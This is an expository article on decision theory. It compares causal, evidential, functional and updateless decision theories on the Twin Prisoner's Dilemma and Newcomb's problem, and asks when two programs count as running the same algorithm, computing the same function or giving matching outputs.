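# Equivalence of decision algorithms by identical output, and agreement by coincidence

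## Decision algorithms and the problems in which their outputs matter twice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts, given what it believes and wants. One can think of the agent as running a decision algorithm, a procedure that takes the agent's information and returns an action. The same procedure returns the same action for the same information, whether a person works through it with pencil and paper or a computer runs it.

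For most choices, this way of thinking adds nothing. When a woman decides whether to take an umbrella, her conclusion affects how wet she gets only through her act of taking it or leaving it. The output of her algorithm matters twice when a second system reaches the same conclusion, or has predicted hers, and what happens to her also depends on that system. Theorists have argued about such cases since 1969 without agreeing, and much of the disagreement is about whether she may count the second appearance of her output among the things she decides.

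### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without communicating. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. The twin version adds one fact, that the other player reasons as the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, pit an agent against a perfect psychological twin. Both players know that they reason alike and from the same considerations. They sit in separate rooms, so neither choice has any causal effect on the other. The payoffs, in dollars that stand for utility, are these:

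| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent $1,000,000, twin $1,000,000 | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | agent $1,000, twin $1,000 |

In either column, defection pays the agent $1,000 more than cooperation. But if the players really do reason alike, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur, and mutual cooperation pays a thousand times as much.

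In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider two identical deterministic agents who play a game once, each knowing that the other is identical. Both must cooperate or both must defect, because their acts are logically connected even though neither causes the other. They also point out that the right choice depends on when someone intervenes. Someone who can edit one agent's code after the copying and before the game should make that agent defect, since the edit doesn't change the other copy. Someone writing the algorithm that both copies will run should make it cooperate. An agent that is already deliberating is in neither position, and the main decision theories disagree about which of the two it should reason from.

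### Newcomb's problem

The older problem has a predictor in place of the twin. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the opaque box holds. But nearly all one-boxers get $1,000,000, while nearly all two-boxers get $1,000.

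Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher David Lewis, hold that the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate mental model of the agent, and this model plays the role of the twin.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) notes that philosophers have reached no consensus on Newcomb's problem in the fifty-seven years since Robert Nozick first discussed it in print. His answer depends on how the predictor works. A predictor who relies on statistical patterns among people could be accurate enough to make causal and evidential decision theory disagree, and Neal recommends taking both boxes in that case. Near-perfect accuracy, he argues, would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If functionalism is right that a mind depends on what its states do and not on what it is made of, the simulated agent is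 conscious too, and the agent cannot tell whether she is in the room or in the simulation. Her choice may then cause the prediction, so Neal recommends taking one box, even though he defends causal decision theory throughout.

### How the theories evaluate an act

Under all the main theories, an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ over which probabilities the agent should use when she supposes that she performs the act.

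Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act using the probabilities of what it would cause. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes an act's expected utility as E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is E(U | do(A = a)). The do-operation removes the influence of the act's usual causes and changes only the act and its effects. The twin's choice is not one of those effects, so the agent assigns the same probability p to her twin's cooperating whichever act she considers. Cooperation is then worth p × $1,000,000 and defection is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent defects whatever p is. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

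Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities, E(U | A = a). The agent asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had done a. Learning that she had cooperated would tell her that her twin had too, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an opponent who takes the same action as the agent only 90% of the time. On the payoffs above, EDT then values cooperation at $900,000 and defection at $101,000. For Newcomb's problem the figures are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The agent must not be certain beforehand of what she will do, because she cannot condition on an act to which she gives probability zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several artificial agents, builds on such evidential reasoning and proposes a counterpart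 to the Nash equilibrium that allows for functional similarities between the players.

The usual complaint against EDT is that it treats every correlation alike. In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking does not cause cancer. On the standard reading of the theory, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because giving it up would do nothing for her health.

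Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) so that an agent could cooperate with her twin and still smoke. She regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. FDT uses the same formula as CDT but applies the do-operation to a different variable, the function's output, and everything that depends on that output changes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence". When the agent supposes that her function returns "defect", she must suppose that her twin defects too, and each gets $1,000. If it returns "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000, so she cooperates. The lesion does not compute her function, so she treats her chance of cancer as fixed and smokes.

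*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces the difference between CDT and FDT in the twin dilemma to two readings of "intervention". Both players have the same source code, which a machine compiles into a policy for each. CDT uses the physical reading, in which an intervention changes the result of compilation for one player only, so the twin's policy stays the same. FDT uses the logical reading, in which an intervention changes how the code compiles in every case, so the twin's policy changes too.

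Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related to FDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposes how a program that knows its own source code, S, should choose an output for an input X. The program models the world as a larger program that calls S, works out what would happen under each possible output, and returns the one whose consequences it prefers. Any part of the world that calls S on X receives the chosen output. If part of the world instead calls a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S, Dai counts the effects there as consequences of the choice too. A UDT agent cooperates with its twin because both players' moves come from calls to S.

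The agent is also "updateless", meaning that it does not discard the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. This makes a difference in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes. An FDT agent, who is updateless in the same sense, takes only the second box, because the predictor filled it in response to the agent's disposition to do so.

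The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes that this is rational in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that the agent should take both boxes because she is then sure to get $1,000 more than if she took only one, though he grants that the people who irrationally take one mostly end up with a million. Unlike Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how much utility its followers achieve on average. Sjölander fairly complains that writers often declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

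### Uncertainty about an answer that is already fixed

FDT and UDT have a difficulty of their own, whichever side is right in that dispute. Both require the agent to reason as though a function could have different outputs on the same input. But a deterministic function has only one output on a given input, and an agent with enough computing power could work it out from the code. The agent's uncertainty about the output is therefore logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes the relevant case, uncertainty about what a known computation will output. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because a reasoner who follows the theory exactly is never unsure of a logical fact.

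Yudkowsky brought the idea into decision theory in his post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), with an example of two calculators. One is on Mars and the other on Venus, and each is about to compute 123 × 456. An observer knows the exact initial state of both but has not done the multiplication. Since she already knows everything that leads up to each display, the usual rules for causal graphs imply that her remaining uncertainty about the two displays should be independent. But if she learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she can conclude that the one on Venus does too, before light has had time to travel between the planets.

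Suppose she has narrowed the product down to 56,088 or 56,086, which she thinks equally likely. If the displays were independent, she should assign a probability of one quarter to the Mars calculator showing 56,088 and the Venus calculator showing 56,086. In fact she assigns this almost no probability, because she trusts both machines to multiply correctly. Yudkowsky infers that her graph needs another node for the result of the abstract computation, with both displays as its descendants. She can update on evidence about this node in the ordinary way. If two calculators out of three showed 56,088 and the third showed 56,086, she would treat all three readings as evidence about the true product, and would presumably favor 56,088.

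An agent in the middle of a decision is in much the same position as this observer with the multiplication. Its code and information already determine what it will choose, but it has not yet worked out what that is. In the twin dilemma as MacDermott and colleagues state it, the agent can find out what its policy does only by deciding. Until then, its uncertainty about the twin's choice is the same as its uncertainty about its own.

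Unlike the observer of the calculators, who waits for an answer, the agent has to produce one. To do so under FDT, it must suppose, for each act in turn, that its function returns that act. All but one of these suppositions are logically false, just as it is false that 123 × 456 equals 56,086. Such suppositions are logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares name the lack of a satisfactory account of them as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula avoids the need for such an account by starting from a graph that already shows what would change if the function's output changed. They consider it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory to explain how an agent could construct such a graph from observation and experiment.

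Much therefore depends on what goes into the graph, and in particular on which other computations an agent settles when it settles the output of "its" algorithm. In Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, the agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, including in every other instance and simulation of that computation. An exact copy in the next room is clearly an instance. Beyond exact copies, the boundary is harder to draw. Dai's S′ need not share a line of code with S, and some other program might agree with the agent on this one occasion for reasons unrelated to the agent's reasoning. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) lists among the open problems how to infer that two nodes stand for the same or similar calculations.

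## Same code, same algorithm, same function, same output

Two programs can be the same in at least four ways, each looser than the one before. They have the same code if their texts match character for character. They may carry out the same algorithm in different code. They are functionally equivalent if they return the same output on every possible input. Output equality requires only that they return the same output in the case at hand.

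Two programs can stand in some of these relations but not others, as a small sorting task shows. Let M be a program that receives a list of three digits and puts them in ascending order by mergesort, which divides the list into shorter lists, sorts those, and merges them. The table compares M with five other programs. The quicksort program picks one digit, moves the smaller digits in front of it and the larger ones behind it, and then treats each side the same way. The lookup table stores the right answer for each of the 1,000 possible lists and does no sorting. The last program prints 1, 2, 3 whatever list it receives.

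| Compared with M | Same code | Same algorithm | Same function | Same output on 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy with renamed variables | no | for most purposes | yes | yes |
| Quicksort program | no | most people would deny it | yes | yes |
| Lookup table | no | most people would deny it | yes | yes |
| Program that prints 1, 2, 3 | no | no | no | yes |

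The last program agrees with M on only six of the 1,000 lists, the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. But if the list happens to be one of these, nobody could tell the programs apart by their output.

### Identical code

Checking whether two programs have identical code takes no analysis of what the code does. Game theorists have used this check to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses for its player. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. CliqueBot gets access to its own code for the comparison through a technique called quining. Howard and McAfee each described such a program. Tennenholtz later noted that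 two CliqueBots form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching programs if the other doesn't switch.

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the reasoning in a 2026 interview that Filan published as *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Suppose each player can either take $1 for herself or give the other player $3. Two CliqueBots give each other $3. Against any other program, a CliqueBot takes the $1, so a player who submits a different program gets at most $1. No one can exploit a CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which also cooperate.

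Two people who write their programs separately will hardly ever produce the same text, and Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to break the scheme. Barasz and colleagues note that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if their programmers had used different systems for encoding programs as numbers. A programmer could add a list of other approved source codes, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones to include. Looser textual tests are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched their opponent's code for a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

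Rewording a program can change its behavior if the program looks at its own text. Suppose one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Most programmers would call these the same strategy, but Filan remarks that the two programs behave differently. Given the first program's code as input, the first cooperates and the second defects, so they are not even functionally equivalent. Renaming the variables in M had no such effect, because M never looks at its own text.

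Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run their opponents instead of reading their code, so these programs treat opponents that act alike the same way. Barasz and colleagues prefer FairBot to CliqueBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

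Requiring identical code is also too strict for the twin dilemma. An FDT agent that counted only character-for-character copies as instances of its algorithm would treat a twin with one extra space in its code as unrelated, and so would defect. The twin would reason in exactly the same way and defect too.

### The same algorithm

The natural remedy is to ignore differences that don't matter and say that the agent settles the output of every program that carries out its algorithm. This requires knowing when two programs carry out the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore included finding a precise definition among his "pie-in-the-sky" problems for the twenty-first century. He wanted an equivalence relation that would count two programs in different languages as one algorithm but keep apart programs that merely compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When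 are two algorithms the same?* that no such relation exists.

Part of their argument is that competent people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example 12 and 46. The version in most textbooks uses division. It divides 46 by 12 and keeps the remainder, 10, then divides 12 by 10 and keeps 2, then divides 10 by 2, finds no remainder, and returns 2. Euclid's own version uses subtraction. It subtracts 12 from 46 three times to reach 10, subtracts 10 from 12 to reach 2, then subtracts 2 from 10 four times, and stops when both numbers are 2. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The nearest multiple of 12 to 46 is 48, at a distance of 2, and 2 divides 12, so this version finishes in two steps without computing 10. Mathematicians call all of these the Euclidean algorithm,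 but the subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not learned division could carry it out.

Translating everything into a simple machine language and comparing the results does not help either, because whether two programs match can depend on the language chosen. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the most natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions may turn into the same program.

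Blass and colleagues give more weight to differences of purpose. Suppose one program computes g, another computes f, and a user wants f(g(x)). She can compute g(x), store it, and run the second program on the result, which is fast but uses memory. Or she can store nothing and recompute each character of g(x) whenever the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. These are different algorithms if time or memory is short, but if both are plentiful, the difference is an implementation detail. Even renaming variables can matter, since a name as long as *War and Peace* would crash a real compiler. In *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, Gurevich and Huggins had earlier made a similar argument against Leslie Lamport, who had proved two different decompositions of one distributed algorithm equivalent. They examined in what sense the two are equivalent and in what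 sense they are not.

Suppose, then, that one person judges every case with one purpose in mind. Her judgments may still fail to form an equivalence relation, because an equivalence relation must be transitive: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass and colleagues illustrate the problem with the way Blass himself puts exam papers in alphabetical order. With 32 papers, his method goes as follows:

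1. Divide the papers into eight stacks of four.
2. Sort each stack by insertion, which means taking up the papers one at a time and putting each in its place.
3. Merge the stacks in pairs, which gives four stacks of eight, then two of sixteen, then one of 32.

Stacks of four are only a convenience, and starting with stacks of two would hardly make it a different algorithm. But with stacks of one, there is nothing to insert, and the method is pure mergesort. The starting stacks can also grow to eight, sixteen, and finally all 32 papers, when there is nothing to merge and the method is pure insertion sort. These six stack sizes give a series of six programs from mergesort to insertion sort, and the algorithm doesn't obviously change at any single step.

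A similar chain starts from quicksort. The usual implementation leaves small parts of the list unsorted, then sorts them at the end with one pass of insertion sort. As the limit on what counts as small rises one element at a time, insertion sort eventually sorts the whole list. Joining the two chains makes mergesort and quicksort the same algorithm by transitivity, at least for lists of a fixed length.

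Lookup tables also give no safe way to tell algorithms apart. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no questions. Each run asks only six of them, because each answer determines the next question. Another program asks all 63 questions at once and looks up the result in a table of 2^63 rows. Intermediate programs ask the first k questions together and the rest one by one. Increasing k by one seems to change only the bookkeeping.

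These chains have the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Such examples show that any precise boundary will be partly arbitrary, but not that every such boundary is useless. The 2014 paper *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* therefore adopts a weaker hypothesis, that there is a family of equivalence relations that capture the intuitive notion to some degree.

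In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) makes a deliberately limited attempt to define an algorithm as a set of programs that are "essentially" the same, much as a rational number is a set of fractions such as 3/5 and 6/10. He lists changes that do not change the algorithm, such as swapping the order of two unrelated processes, running two unrelated processes in one loop instead of two, or running a loop one time fewer and repeating its contents once afterwards. Yanofsky says any relation of this kind must fall between treating every program as its own algorithm and treating programs as the same whenever they compute the same function.

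Yanofsky's definition covers only descriptions of primitive recursive functions, which build everything from a few basic operations and loops whose length is fixed in advance. It gives the set of these algorithms a tidy mathematical structure that the set of programs lacks. But he grants that others could choose more or fewer rules, and calls the question of whether two programs are essentially the same "a subjective decision". Blass and colleagues, who discuss an earlier draft, conclude that his definition is not what Shore asked for.

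The lack of a sharp boundary between same and different algorithms matters for a decision theory. In FDT's graph, for example, the twin's choice either depends on the node for the agent's function or it doesn't. Imagine a row of players in which the first is the agent's exact copy, the last is a lookup table, and each differs from the next by a trivial edit. An agent who cooperates with those who share her algorithm must stop cooperating somewhere along the row, but nothing in the programs determines where. She could instead use a numerical measure of similarity or look for a relation with a sharp definition.

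### The same function

Functional equivalence is precisely defined and transitive. Dai uses this sense in *Towards a New Decision Theory* when he calls the subroutine S′ logically equivalent to the agent's program S. It doesn't matter how S′ computes its output, so the mergesort program, the quicksort program and the lookup table all count as equivalent.

He also mentions looser relations. S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, which raises the separate question of when two outputs match under different labels. Or S′ might agree with S on only some inputs. Functional equivalence is stricter than the choice at hand requires, because Dai's agent chooses an output for one particular input X. If S′ returns the same output as S on X, it affects the part of the world that calls it on X just as S would, whatever it would return for other inputs.

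Some computer scientists find computing the same function far too loose a relation for their purposes. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, objects that, when the task is to find the network of lowest total weight that connects a set of points, the relation groups an efficient method with an exhaustive search. He proposes a distance between programs that compute the same function.

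Functional equivalence also has the practical drawback that no general procedure can detect it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* derives this from Rice's theorem, also called the Uspenskii–Rice theorem. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

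The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as CliqueBot. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that takes any two programs, always finishes, and correctly reports whether they compute the same function. Then one can write a program D that works like this:

1. D obtains its own source code.
2. D runs the checker on itself and CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with every opponent.
3. If the checker reports that they compute the same function, D defects against every opponent. If the checker reports that they don't, D cooperates with every opponent.

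If the checker outputs "same", D always defects, so it differs from CooperateBot. If the checker outputs "different", D always cooperates, so it computes the same function as CooperateBot. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. The general theorem has the same proof, with CooperateBot replaced by any program that has the property and the always-defecting program replaced by any program that lacks it. Doubrovinski notes that functional equivalence is "Π⁰₂-complete", which implies that even a hypothetical device that could tell which programs halt would not be enough to decide it.

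The theorem rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs, but it is still possible to prove that two particular programs are equivalent. The sorting programs are easy to check because each of them halts and there are only 1,000 lists to try. An agent may know that a certain predictor is equivalent to it because an engineer has proved it, yet be unable to find out which other programs are also equivalent to it.

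### Constant programs

An agent about to choose usually already has its information. One can write that information into the code, so that S and the input X together become a program that takes no input. This is a constant program, and its code alone determines its single output.

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) treats both the agent and its world as constant programs. His version of Newcomb's problem contains two such programs, agent() and agent2(). The first returns 1 for taking one box or 2 for taking both. The second is the predictor's program, and its output determines whether the opaque box is filled. The agent knows that agent2() returns the same output as agent(), but the programs may otherwise differ. If the agent looked only for places where the world calls agent(), it would conclude that its choice does not affect the prediction. Nesov thinks it should instead work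 out for itself what depends on its choice. Since the two outputs are equal, returning 1 yields $1,000,000 and returning 2 yields $1,000.

This result is attractive because a good predictor may well use a method of its own. But it creates a problem for constant programs. Functional equivalence requires agreement on every input, and a constant program has no inputs to vary. For two constant programs that halt, the third relation is therefore the same as the fourth, and they are functionally equivalent exactly when they return the same output.

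Comparing programs by the function they compute distinguishes far less when there is only one possible input. A program that picks one of two actions for each of ten possible inputs can compute any of 2^10, or 1,024, functions, so two such programs that agree on all ten inputs probably have something in common. With a single fixed input there are only two functions, and every player that halts with a legal move is either a cooperator or a defector, regardless of how it reached that move or what it would have done in other circumstances. The cooperators include CooperateBot, which does no reasoning, a UDT agent that has reasoned carefully about its twin, a program that cooperates because some very large number turned out to be prime, and a program whose author meant to type "defect" and made a mistake.

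Varying the inputs can avoid the collapse, but this requires deciding which part of a constant program is the input, and the program itself doesn't determine that. M and the program that prints 1, 2, 3 agree on the list 3, 1, 2 but differ on almost any other list. Similarly, one could compare players by how they would have responded to other opponents or other information. But if the list 3, 1, 2 is written into M, one could regard the list as the input and mergesort as the procedure, or one could equally regard the mergesort code and the list together as the input and a general-purpose interpreter as the procedure. Under the second division, every program computes the same function, because each is the interpreter applied to some text. Nesov deliberately discards these divisions and leaves the agent to reconstruct all the dependencies from scratch.

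The collapse makes it easier to classify a constant program that halts, since one can simply run it. The agent cannot use this method on itself, though. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) describes a hypothetical agent with two tools, a "Simulator" that runs programs for a limited number of steps and a "Correlator" that looks for proofs that two source codes are similar in structure. If the agent simulates the world, it soon reaches a call to its own code, which simulates the world again, endlessly. The Correlator can avoid this regress because it can establish that two programs return the same output without computing it. A commenter doubted that running programs and comparing their code would suffice for every case. To see that f() + g() equals g() + f() when neither can be evaluated, an agent also seems to need the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter.

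A proof based on two programs' similar structure explains why their outputs agree, and that explanation would hold whichever action the programs returned. Running two unrelated programs and getting "cooperate" from both doesn't explain the agreement, although both methods yield a statement of the same form, A() = B().

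## When two outputs count as the same

The equation A() = B() makes sense only if the two programs' outputs can be compared. Actions are harder to compare than numbers, because an agent and her twin in another room never perform literally the same act. If both cooperate, each gives up her own sure $1,000. Calling both acts "cooperate" pairs them, and someone has to choose that pairing. In a symmetric game, one pairing is so natural that it is easy to overlook the choice.

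### Two numbered copies

Dai found a problem in which the natural pairing fails, and his own theory could not solve it. An experimenter copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its number and chooses option A or option B, without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

Both copies run the same program S but on different inputs, so their choices are two values of one function, S(1) and S(2). These values may be equal or different, since a function can return A for both inputs or A for one and B for the other.

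Under UDT1, Dai's name for the original version of his theory, a copy that receives the input 1 looks for the best output for that input. It therefore has to know what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). Dai shows that neither possible answer works:

- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies then choose the same option whatever happens, and get nothing.
- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options now seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

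Treating the outputs as independent wouldn't help. If copy 1 thought S(2) equally likely to be A or B, each option would be worth $5, and both copies would again break the tie the same way.

Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a whole input-output map. The agent puts its number aside and considers every map it could implement:

| Map | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
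| S1 | A | A | $0 |
| S2 | B | B | $0 |
| S3 | A | B | $10 |
| S4 | B | A | $10 |

S3 and S4 tie for best. If the agent's tie-breaking rule picks S3, each copy then looks up its own number in that map, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Breaking ties the same way hurt the copies under UDT1, but it helps them here because they are choosing from the same list of maps.

Some readers thought the problem too easy to be interesting, since a person would soon think of having copy 1 take A and copy 2 take B. Dai replied that he wanted an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other one, and that his example showed the limits of reasoning from logical correlation alone. He called the fix straightforward when all the agents share the same source code and preferences, but he had no such fix for agents that differ.

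Nesov saw the example as essentially a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the labels no longer match one player's "cooperate" with the other's. He suggested changing the rule so that the copies must give the same answer, and argued that this shouldn't matter because their numbers already tell them apart. Swapping the letters on copy 2's buttons makes this change and leaves the rest of the problem as it was. But whether a UDT1 agent does well by assuming that S(1) = S(2) depends on how the buttons are labeled. With the new labels, both letters seem to be worth $10, so both copies break the tie in favor of A and collect the money.

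The same trick can make both players defect in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose button X means "cooperate" in the agent's room and "defect" in her twin's, button Y means the reverse, and both players know this. If the agent assumes that they will press the same letter, she expects $0 from X and $1,001,000 from Y, so she presses Y and defects. Her twin makes the same assumption, expects $1,001,000 from X, and defects too. Each gets $1,000. They would have cooperated if they had matched their acts by payoff instead of by letter.

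### Players with different roles

Matching by payoff works in the twin dilemma because the players' positions are mirror images. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* considers a game in which they are not. An experimenter clones a deterministic agent, randomly makes one clone a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. They then play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the guard gets one point more than an inmate would in the same position:

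| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function for her own observations. The guard has observed that she is a guard, so she intervenes on the function's output for guards. The inmate's act comes from the output for inmates, which is a separate node in the graph. Neither node depends on the other, since a function can return "cooperate" for one role and "defect" for the other without contradiction. The guard therefore treats the inmate's act as fixed. Defecting earns her 2 points more if the inmate cooperates and 4 more if the inmate defects, so she defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they end up with 0 and −1 instead of 4 and 3.

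Even if both outputs come from some shared computation C further up in the graph, the guard's intervention on the output for guards doesn't change the inmate's act, because the do-operation cuts that output's link to C.

Schwarz asks about this gap in general terms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns a different act for one problem may hold fixed what it returns for another. He points out that if she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. If she may hold the other output fixed, the guard and the inmate both defect.

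As in Dai's problem, the agent can escape by choosing a map from roles to acts. Averaged over the two roles, cooperating in both yields 3.5 points, either mixed map yields 0.5, and defecting in both yields −0.5. The agent must take this average as though she did not yet know her role. A guard who cared only about her own payoff as a guard would pick the map on which guards defect and inmates cooperate, which would give her 6. An inmate who reasoned the same way would pick the opposite map, which would give him 5, so both would defect.

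A commenter on the post cited a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that returns a policy instead of a single act. The post's author agreed that this version seems to solve the problem, and added a note that the criticism applies to the paper's formulas but not necessarily to the theory Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

The calculation with maps does not depend on whether the guard's output is the same as the inmate's. If the guard's options were renamed "unlock the door" and "keep it locked", and the inmate's "stay quiet" and "shout", the two players would have no output in common, but there would still be four maps, with the same payoffs as before.

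### MacAskill's calculators

So far the labels have belonged to the players' options. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that whether two physical devices run the same algorithm also depends on how someone reads their symbols. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators of different design that give equivalent answers to the same sum. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that works identically, except that it shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator displays 4 and the foreign one −4.

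If the minus sign means in the foreign land what it means here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and outputs its negative, so the two devices run different algorithms. If people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the devices run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor who simulates the agent has run the agent's algorithm. Under FDT, the agent should then take one box on one reading of the simulation's symbols and two boxes on another.

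We can't tell from the displays which calculator, if either, contains the other's function as a part. The foreign calculator may compute the true sum and then change the sign, but the ordinary calculator may equally compute the foreign answer and then change the sign back.

A better answer, from a commenter on MacAskill's post, is that the calculators are isomorphic and nobody needs to decide whether they are "the same". Two programs are isomorphic in this sense if some one-to-one relabeling of inputs and outputs turns one program's behavior into the other's. For the calculators, the relabeling leaves the inputs alone and flips the sign of every output. The commenter imagined an agent who says "two-box" while her simulation says "deux boîtes". She can compare the outcome in which they return "one-box" and "une boîte" with the one in which they return "two-box" and "deux boîtes", and she prefers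 the first. She can ignore any differences in speed or power use between herself and the simulation unless the payoffs depend on them.

This answer works for Newcomb's problem because the predictor's method determines which relabeling matters. Suppose the simulation ends by turning a lamp on or off, and a machine fills the opaque box if the lamp is on. The agent needs to know whether the lit lamp corresponds to taking one box or two. Once she knows this, she can call the lit lamp "one", "two" or "−4" without changing what is in the box.

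MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to look for a theory of when two physical processes perform the same computation. Most such theories require only some mapping from physical states to computational states, and so many mappings are available that a single process may be running a great many algorithms at once. In his harder example, some part of the US economy happens to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. Supposing a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, so the agent would have to weigh economic changes that plainly have nothing to do with her choice.

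Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, agreed that this was a big challenge and that a successful theory must not have this consequence. But he replied that Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, and that logical counterfactuals might be subjective too, though he granted that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. He also thought that anyone who explains minds as computations needs facts about which computations are running. For instance, whether an organism is suffering should depend on its computations and not on what it is made of. If he is right, the problem is not unique to FDT, but an FDT agent still needs to know which mappings to use.

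There must be some restriction on how one program's outputs may be paired with another's. With two possible acts, there are only two one-to-one pairings, and for any two outputs, one of those pairings makes them match. CooperateBot matches a program that always defects if the labels are swapped. So if an agent may choose the pairing after seeing the outputs, every constant program that returns one of two acts matches every other. The calculators meet a much stricter standard, because a single rule, "flip the sign", works for every sum.

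A constant program has no other inputs to try, so the corresponding standard would be that the pairing holds whichever act the agent returns. But this standard relies on logical counterfactuals, and MacAskill objects that without an account of them, FDT is more the promise of a theory than a new theory.

### A program that always disagrees

At least one kind of program has the pairing of outputs built in. Let N be a program that runs the agent's program S on the agent's input and returns whichever of the two available acts S does not return. N has different code from S, computes a different function and never returns the same output as S. But anyone who knows how N works can infer either output from the other.

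Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses N and fills the opaque box if and only if N returns "two boxes":

| Agent takes | N returns | Opaque box | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | "two boxes" | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | "one box" | empty | $1,000 |

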